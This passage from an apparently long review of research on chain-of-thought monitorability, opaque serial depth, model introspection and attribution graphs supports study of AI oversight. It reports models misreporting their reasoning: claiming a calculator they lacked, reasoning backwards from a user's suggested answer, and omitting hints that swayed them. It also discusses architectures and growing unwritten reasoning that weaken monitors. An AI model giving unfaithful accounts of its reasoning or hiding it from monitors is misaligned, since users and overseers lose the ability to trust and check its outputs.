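Filler would not have this effect. If the model wrote ten full stops instead, the extra positions would let it do more work in parallel, but any path through them would still cross at most four layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases an argument about oversight on this limit. In a standard transformer, information from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through written tokens, so if a task needs a long enough sequence of steps, the model has to write some of them down.

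However, a cleverer method can follow eight links in a single pass through the same four layers, twice as many as the simple method. Suppose the text lists the facts from the top of the company downwards. In layer 1, the position for each employee can look up the entry for that employee's manager, which gives it two links of the chain. In layer 2 it can look up another two-link result and reach four, and in layer 3 it can reach eight in the same way. Layer 4 can then carry the result to the final position. The number of steps a person would take is therefore a poor guide to how many layers a problem needs.

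Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a measure from complexity theory called circuit depth. They break the network into elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers (by adding, multiplying, or taking the larger or smaller) or applies a reasonably smooth function to one. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network *f* is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

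Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*))

Circuits count only if their size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, because an enormous lookup table could compute anything in a few steps. The researchers mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the written tokens, and call the greatest depth between them opaque serial depth.

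Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so researchers calculate upper bounds on its depth. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 9, partly because adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds. For Gemma 3-4B, the bound is 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, or 6,206 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the number of tokens adds 10 to the bound. For the largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,662. Each step counted is a single arithmetic operation, so 6,206 steps may amount to rather few steps of what a person would call reasoning.

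The theory behind the measure supports a general limit on what a model can compute in one pass. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time have no shallow circuit, including planning a series of actions under uncertainty. But these results concern problems that grow without bound, so they cannot be used to determine whether a particular model can plan a particular theft or solve a particular equation in one pass.

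The limit also doesn't guarantee that the written steps are readable. A model might write abbreviations that only it can interpret, or put the information in its choice of words. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count outputs only if the model learned to produce them by imitating human-understandable material, they include no new kinds of output that this training never gave a meaning, and developers have not altered the model to treat them as a code for something else. Text still counts if training has made it harder to follow, so the researchers accept that their measure is only a proxy. By that measure, depth in models with public weights mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

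### Measured growth in unwritten reasoning

Tests of what models can do without writing their working show much faster growth. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier had managed problems of about 6 minutes. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The times estimate difficulty for people, and a problem with a short solution can still take a student 40 minutes if the key idea is hard to find. In the abstract of the underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute (2026) write that many of the properties that let people monitor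 models are weakening, some faster than expected.

Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published account of its testing, and writes that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Lindsey gives this as one reason the team now works more on tools that inspect activations directly.

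Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when the base model, which has only been trained to predict text, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all the leading laboratories to publish their models' perplexity and how well they reason without written steps.

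If the link between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning holds, models' ability to reason without writing will keep growing as a side effect of ordinary progress, because the first stage of training aims to lower perplexity. But a model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write them when it is free to, and Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies for how well a reader can monitor a model.

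Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth and minutes of student time aren't directly comparable, but a jump from 6 minutes to 40 with so little change in depth suggests that earlier models were far from the limit their layers imposed. Later models may do more in each layer, spread more of the work across positions, or recall results that earlier models had to derive. Slow growth in depth is therefore weak evidence that a model's unwritten reasoning is growing slowly.

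### Designs that feed vectors back

Pachocki made the statement in response to a controversy over Astra's design. Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer and that this would hide some or all of its reasoning. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. A 10-layer block run four times has roughly the depth of an ordinary 40-layer model, with far fewer parameters. Information from the last loop at one token can still reach the first loop at the next token only through the text.

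The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), rejects looping as the explanation for Astra's short chains of thought. He thinks it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of the article, Raschka points to two models in OpenAI's previous generation. Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody called Sol harder to interpret for that reason. This is a fair point about length, but it doesn't explain how Astra does so well when it may not write any steps at all. Looping could matter there, since Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve performance without written steps.

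How much a looped model can read back depends greatly on the number of loops. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with only 7 million parameters that solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps, none of them in words. They also found that in ordinary looped models, later loops can overwrite correct deductions and even undo a finished solution. To prevent this, they trained the model to select what to keep in a running summary, which takes up the same amount of memory however many loops the model runs. Such a model would have no complete record of its earlier steps even within one forward pass, although a researcher could save every one of them.

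Other designs let a model carry vectors from one token to the next. Recurrent blocks update a running state at every token, so depth grows with the length of the text. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of such a network at the number of layers plus the number of tokens, compared with only the number of layers for a standard transformer. With 34 layers and 100,000 tokens, the depth is about 100,000 instead of 34. Information in the recurrent design still moves only up through the layers and forward to later tokens.

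Continuous chain of thought, as in a method called COCONUT, removes that restriction. The model uses its last layer's output vector as the next input, in place of a token. In the toy example, everything that layer 4 computed at "is", including how close "eight" came to "8", would enter layer 1 at the next position and pass through all four layers. The depth of unwritten reasoning then grows with every vector the model feeds back. For a model the size of Gemma 3-4B, each vector can hold over 2,000 times as many bits as a token. Sheffield and colleagues single out full-bandwidth transformers, which pass such vectors along beside ordinary text, as a design that could greatly increase depth.

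A model that feeds vectors back to itself instead of tokens could consult far more of its earlier computation than today's models can, while a person reading its output would see less of it. Developers can also train the network through these vectors, adjusting them to be useful to the next step without any pressure to resemble words. A researcher with the weights could still recompute the vectors from the input, but small rounding differences could build up from step to step. Drawing a token removes those differences because it selects a single word.

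A persistent memory that stores vectors between sessions would give a model the most access to its earlier computation. The stored vectors could come from any amount of earlier computation that was never written out, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of a system with such a memory as unbounded.

How much computation these designs hide depends on whether anyone can read the vectors. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over up to 48 steps, passing both the draft and a set of vectors from each step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares it with the matching ordinary Gemma model. If what passes between steps is unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma. In typical use, the model stops after 12 to 16 steps, and the ratio is about a third of that. If what passes between steps is readable,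 DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma.

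## What it means to report reasoning, and four ways of failing to

Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and a user asks how it got that answer. The model replies that it identified the animal as a spider and recalled that spiders have eight legs. The swapping experiments described earlier suggest that this would be roughly true of Claude. But a model could produce the same explanation by consulting its earlier states, by working out "spider" again from the word "webs", or by imitating the way people explain such answers.

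A self-report is a statement a model makes about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. A self-report of reasoning is a claim about which information or steps led to a particular output. Such a claim can be true without being introspective, because introspection depends on how the model produced it. Researchers disagree about what introspection requires, so the same reply can count as introspective under one definition but not another.

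### A causal link from state to report

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose the deliberately lightweight definition of introspection that eggsyntax discussed. It requires a model's report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a poem because imitation of human writers explains the account better than a causal link does.

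Their positive example concerns sampling temperature, which has no human counterpart for a model to imitate. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style and the style affected the answer, so the answer was causally connected to the temperature. The researchers gave these as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

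Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, did measure it, using four newer models at 21 temperatures. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their judgements of their own sentences were no better than chance or than other models' judgements of the same sentences. Temperature was a poor test in any case, because it takes effect after the last layer. No activation contains it, and a model can infer it only from the sampled words.

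Song and colleagues also object to the definition itself. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says they have a fever. This is introspection under the definition, because an internal state has caused an accurate report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer and said the same.

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that lightweight definitions of introspection cover ordinary self-monitoring. A smart heating system measures the temperature of each room, adjusts itself and sends the readings to its owner's phone, yet nobody thinks it introspects. One could reply that introspection must concern mental states, which a heating system lacks. Zakharova answers that a closely related definition, by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, doesn't require a system to represent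 its states *as* mental. The monitoring mechanism could then be identical in a heating system and in a system that introspects.

This objection matters most to people who want to treat introspection as evidence of a mind. Someone who only wants to know how a model reached an answer would welcome a model that monitored its reasoning as reliably as a heating system monitors room temperature. For that person, the thermometer case is the bigger problem, because a report that anyone could have made from the transcript adds no information.

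### An advantage over outside observers

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that outside observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

Anyone with a language model's weights and the full transcript can recompute its activations, so a useful definition of privileged access has to limit the outside observer. Aoki and colleagues' strict definition limits the observer's evidence to the model's input and output texts. Under this definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if the observer cannot reliably recover it but the model can access it because its internal states encode it.

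Song and colleagues limit the computation instead. Let *p* be the process by which a model gets information about its own state, *R* the reliability of a process and *C* its computational cost. Then *p* counts as introspection only if

*R*(*p*) > *R*(*q*) for every process *q* available to an outsider with *C*(*q*) ≤ *C*(*p*)

where the outsider has no special knowledge of the situation. The model can make mistakes, and a more expensive interpretability tool can outperform it. Suppose a model can name an intermediate step in one sentence, while an outsider would have to train a probe to find it. The model then has privileged access even if the probe is more accurate. But once someone has trained the probe, using it may take only a dot product, which is much less computation than writing a sentence. The result then depends on whether the cost of training counts, and on whether having a trained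 probe is special knowledge. The definition doesn't settle either point.

In contrast to the temperature results, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond to a given prompt. Both findings can be right because they concern different things. Access to what a model would answer is also different from access to how it would reach that answer.

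### Recognising a state as well as expressing it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The first is accuracy. The second is grounding, which means the description would change if the state were different. The third, internality, requires the state to influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that infers from its own strange replies that it has been manipulated fails this test.

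The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent that it is in a state, either before it reports the state or while it does so. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that make a model more likely to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation would then lead it to say "love". The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model would not have represented its own state until it said the word.

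To get around this, Lindsey planted concepts in Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed any unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards "love" does not push it towards "yes", so on this reasoning a model that answers "yes" must first have registered something about its state. Lindsey acknowledges that the results do not show metacognitive representations directly.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think a "yes" shows less than this. For introspection, they require both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation that is *about* another representation. Using activations is not enough, because a language model does that in every task, including ones nobody calls introspection, such as labelling a film review as negative.

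Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length exceeds a threshold. If planting a concept lengthens the vector, the rule will reliably detect the change and correctly answer a yes-or-no question about it, even though it responds only to length. They would be more persuaded by a signal that also responded to other kinds of abnormality and that other processes used, for example to make an answer more cautious. The signal should also fire for an altered vector of normal length, but not for a long vector that hasn't been altered. They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation.

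Their definition is close to Lindsey's, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as evidence, but it has practical consequences. A length detector might be useful for flagging alterations, but it would miss any that left the length unchanged, and it could not describe any step of the model's reasoning.

### Three hard cases

The table below applies the definitions to three cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, because the researchers discuss only some of the cases.

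| Case | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct explanation copied from textbooks | Unclear | No: a reader of the textbook does as well | No: not grounded | No: no privileged access |
| A report based on a written chain of thought | Yes, if the model used those steps | No, if the outsider can read them too | No: not internal | No: no privileged access |
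| A past state worked out again from the text | No: the text causes both state and report | Only if outsiders cannot do it as cheaply | No: not grounded in the past state | No: nothing second-order |

Lindsey gives an example of the textbook case: a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because developers trained it to. The architecture helps cause that sentence, as it does everything the model writes. Comșa and Shanahan require a *relevant* causal connection but don't spell out what makes one relevant. Lindsey's grounding criterion excludes the case more clearly, because a network of another design, trained on the same text, would describe itself in the same way. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, excludes it on different grounds, arguing that a model must construct an introspective thought on the spot rather than retrieve it from memory. A copied explanation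 may still be all that a user needs, but the model would give the same explanation if it were false.

For the second case, suppose a model solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing 21, then 42, then 49, and later cites those steps when a user asks how it got the answer. Comșa and Shanahan would accept this as introspection, even if the steps were in an inner monologue that the user never saw. Ackerman at first assumed that introspection must happen without any output, but leaned towards dropping this requirement, with some unease, after a reader objected that a single forward pass allows very little thinking. It hardly seems introspective for a person to say "Cupboard" when asked whether they know where a dish is, and to conclude from hearing this that they do know.

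Which side is right matters little for finding out how the model reached 49. If the written steps produced the answer, the text already records the reasoning, and anyone with access can read it. A report can therefore be as good as a user could want without being introspective. The harder question is whether the written steps produced the answer.

The third case is the spider, which the model can infer again from "webs". The text then causes both the original state and the reply, and the state doesn't affect the reply. Singh and colleagues discuss a similar process, self-simulation, in which a model predicts its own behaviour by internally computing the response it would give. They accept that this can involve privileged access, because an outsider cannot recover the response from the prompt. But the prediction comes from an ordinary computation, so nothing second-order is involved. Inferring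 the spider doesn't even require privileged access, since almost any capable model would infer it from the same text.

Only an intervention can distinguish working out the intermediate step again from reading back a stored state. Suppose a researcher replaces the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at the last position of the prompt, the model answers "6", and the researcher then asks which animal it had in mind. The model should say "ant" if it reads its stored state, but it will say "spider" if it works out the animal again from the prompt, even though a spider has eight legs.

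Without an intervention, a model that works out the answer again will often give the right account of its original reasoning, but this method is least reliable when the original computation went wrong. A model that misread a question the first time may read it correctly the second time, and then describe reasoning that would have led to a different answer.

### Four meanings of "cannot report"

A model can fail to give a true account of its reasoning in four ways, each of which needs different evidence and has a different remedy.

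In some cases, no causal path leads from the state to the answer. This is true of the final probabilities of "8" and "eight", and of a chain of thought that the chat software has deleted. The model may still guess correctly, but no prompt or further training can make it read back something that the software doesn't pass on. Researchers can establish this from the system's design alone.

In other cases, a path from the state to the report exists, but the state is in a form that the model does not report from. For example, a representation of where a sentence is heading might shape the next ten words without any later layer turning it into a statement about the model. Evidence for this would be an intervention that changed what the model did but not what it reported. In that case, training might teach the model to turn the representation into a report.

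A model may also answer from general knowledge and misdescribe itself. The poem report is one example, as is a model that adds two numbers by one method but describes the method taught in schools. Several of these researchers compare such errors with human ones, citing *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Singh and colleagues cite it as evidence that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour, and as a reason for caution about models. Ackerman writes that people credit cues they could not have used and deny using cues they did use. They are explaining themselves much as they would explain somebody else, rather than lying.

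In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) read Nisbett and Wilson as describing a real ability to notice that something unusual has happened, combined with an invented account of what it was. They argue that models show the same combination when they detect a planted concept but name the wrong one. If so, an invented explanation does not prove that the model had no access to its own states. However, the comparison concerns the pattern of errors, and people and networks could make similar errors through very different mechanisms.

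Lastly, a model may be able to state something but withhold it. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. The original models' poor performance therefore seems to have come partly from how they had learned to respond. Withholding needn't involve an intention to deceive, since a trained habit of refusing is enough. A different prompt might bring the information out, so a tool that reads it from the activations recovers something the model did not say, but not necessarily something it could not say. The tool may still be essential to someone who can't rely on the model to answer.

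Evidence for one of these failures does not establish another. A false explanation shows that a model misdescribed itself, but the model may have had access to the correct information and given a more familiar answer instead. If a tool finds "spider" in the activations and the reply doesn't mention it, the model may have been unable to report it, may have withheld it, or may not have been asked about it. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when models denied detecting a planted concept, their middle layers favoured "yes" far more than in control runs, and later layers suppressed the signal. That could be a form of withholding, or the signal may never have been in a form that the model can use in its reports.

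Improvement after training is also ambiguous. Singh and colleagues warn that training may install a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an existing ability. The Claude variants are better evidence of withholding than most, because their training targeted refusals, not introspection. Likewise, a model's wrong explanations show misdescription, but they don't prove that its past states are gone and the path is therefore missing.

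## Explanations that do not match the computation

To show that a model has misdescribed its own reasoning, researchers need an account of the computation other than the model's own. An attribution graph can provide one by showing which internal features caused others, and which caused the output, on a single prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic used these graphs to compare the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model, with the model's written description of it.

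### How an attribution graph is made

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers first build a substitute for the feed-forward steps that contain them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a separate network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units, called features, reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones. Researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the original outputs with few features active at a time, which makes the features easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

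On a small 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder led to the same top next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the output it imitates, and copy the attention weights from the original run. The substitute then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it may do so through different steps. Nobody can interpret what the error nodes contain.

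The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* measures a direct effect:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is, and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from *s* to *t*. With the attention weights fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose an "ends in 6" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "6 plus 9" feature, so it contributes 3. If an "ends in 9" feature contributes 2 and another feature contributes −1, the total is 4, and the "6 plus 9" feature becomes active if 4 is above its threshold.

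Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, but the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, so researchers manually group features that have similar roles.

The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening on that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) begins with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model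 answered "Sacramento".

Effects on the final answer are the most convincing test. The way researchers apply an intervention guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so observing those effects proves little. The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. If Claude explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would describe a real part of the computation but omit the direct connection.

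### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph contains several parallel paths. One works with rough sizes, and its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, where "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". A path of intermediate precision also contributes. Together, the paths are enough to determine the answer. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95.

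Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths separately. Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, and the tens digit stayed the same. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

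The feature for the pair 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year of publication. That year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995, so the correct prediction ends in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is partly correct, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to determine the last digit. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

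Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it. It learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but it develops its internal method of adding during training without any such examples.

This case shows misdescription from general knowledge, one of the four ways a model can fail to report its reasoning. The last-digit features could still have influenced the explanation through the KV cache, but the experiment did not test whether the model could turn them into a statement about itself. The researchers traced what caused the model to answer "95", but not what caused it to describe carrying. They could switch the last-digit features so that the model answers 98, and see whether its explanation changes too. The wording of the question may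 also matter. Someone who asks how to get 95 often wants a method they can check, and the school method is a good answer.

The graph's own description of the addition is in some doubt. In a review of later work on these methods, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. The graphs contain lookup tables instead. Transcoders can break a smooth geometric structure into many separate features, so the tables may be partly a product of the tool. Neither description resembles carrying a 1, so the model's explanation seems wrong in either case.

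### Planning a rhyme

An explanation drawn from general knowledge can also be true. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the end of the line and then pick a word that rhymed.

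These features also shaped the words in between. "Rabbit" promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they tried a similar intervention at each position in the carrot poem, it had an effect only at the line break.

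If Claude said that it chose "rabbit" first and then wrote towards it, it would be roughly right, but it might well say so only because human poets describe their work that way. Its school explanation of addition could come from the same habit of imitation, and we can tell that the explanation of rhyme is much more accurate only by examining the computation. Even for rhyme, the accuracy may vary from poem to poem. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

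Later studies of open models found much less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a process as planning only if an internal representation causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to write preceding text that makes that word fit. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest showed a simple form of planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because features for "accountant" were already active. Boosting such features helped smaller models choose "an" where they had wrongly chosen "a".

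The same researchers could change a couplet's rhyme by altering features at the end of its first line. The two larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not suit it any better than the original words did, so the models carried the rhyme forward mostly without writing the rest of the line to fit it.

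Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of open models and found that in the largest ones, the probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did, although a probe could read the rhyme there. Those models kept using information from the last word of the first line.

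Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing everything at the line break, in every layer, moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the 2025 finding applies, not as a refutation, which seems right because these models are much smaller. But it means "I planned the rhyme" could be a fair description from Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemma-3-27B and a false one from Llama-3.1-70B.

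### Faithful, invented and backwards reasoning

The addition and rhyme cases concern computation that the model did not write down. When a model does write out its reasoning, researchers call the text faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation while it wrote three chains of thought.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote that it computed the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model had no evident way of calculating. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number. The graph for this problem showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers conclude that the model was guessing. They concede that it could have done some work their tools missed, such as favouring digits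 that are common in cosines.

In the remaining case, the model had to compute the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model taking the 4 from the user's message, dividing it by 5, and writing the resulting 0.8 as though it were the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a figure close to 0.8 would be weak evidence by itself. The researchers got stronger evidence by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for division by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they suggested other answers, the written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. Changing the suggested answer in the square-root problem did not affect the result.

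A reader who saw only one of these texts would have trouble detecting the backwards reasoning, because each step follows from the one before. Someone who reran the prompt with different suggestions would detect it without looking inside the model. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the calculation, but not why the model attended to it, because the method copies the attention weights without tracing their causes.

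### Whether written reasoning admits to a hint

In a larger set of tests, experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, and keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. The hint must have influenced the answer in those cases, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The hint may be the user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

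In 2025, tests of this kind found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

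Models were least open about hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the user's opinion (53.9%). Young had predicted that they would be least open about hints in metadata and hints that exploited the grading. Appeals to consistency and opinion are common in conversation, so a user is more likely to encounter them than a leaked answer key.

The percentages depend on the classifier as well as the model. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement, since a model may mention the hint without saying that it mattered. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 texts, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Comparing models scored by the same classifier is therefore more informative than any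 single rate. Outsiders can't run the test properly on many of the newest closed models, because developers release only a summary of the chain of thought.

Young also searched for keywords that indicate acknowledgement and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including harmless parts. Either way, the model was able to report the influence, and someone who can read the full chain of thought can find it without an interpretability tool.

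Tests with planted hints may exaggerate how often models give unfaithful explanations in everyday use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, apparently because of a bias towards yes or no that the arguments never mentioned. The rate was up to 13% in commercial models, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The method catches only biases that lead to a contradiction, so the true rate of unfaithful reasoning could be considerably higher.

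### When an arithmetic answer is settled

A model could also settle on an answer while reading the question, then write out reasoning that played no part in reaching it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model wrote out B = 5 and then A = 6. The researchers trained linear probes on 10,000 puzzles to read the value of each variable, with a separate probe for every layer and token position, and tested them on 2,000 other puzzles.

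Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe identified A in only 17.9% of puzzles and B in 50.5%. Once the model was writing, the figures rose to nearly 100%, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and accuracy for A before the written steps never exceeded 26%. The probes never reliably identified variables that the answer did not depend on, which suggests that the model did not compute them.

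A probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so the researchers also took vectors from a run on one puzzle and put them into a run on another. Replacing vectors in the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the first puzzle, but replacing them in the question had little effect, even though the question contained everything needed to solve the puzzle. Each value depended mainly on the most recent equation that stated or produced it.

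These models, then, solved these puzzles as they wrote out the steps. Other tasks give different results. Kudo and colleagues discuss an experiment on sports questions in which a probe could predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. The model could probably answer those questions from memory, so it did not need the steps.

Newer models may need written steps less in arithmetic too. The sum that Claude Opus 4.5 solved without writing anything, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, is harder than most of the puzzles in this study. A model that can solve it internally might work out a puzzle's answer before it starts to write, so its written steps could be correct but contribute little to the answer. Experimenters would have to repeat the test on such a model to find out.

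### How far the traced cases generalise

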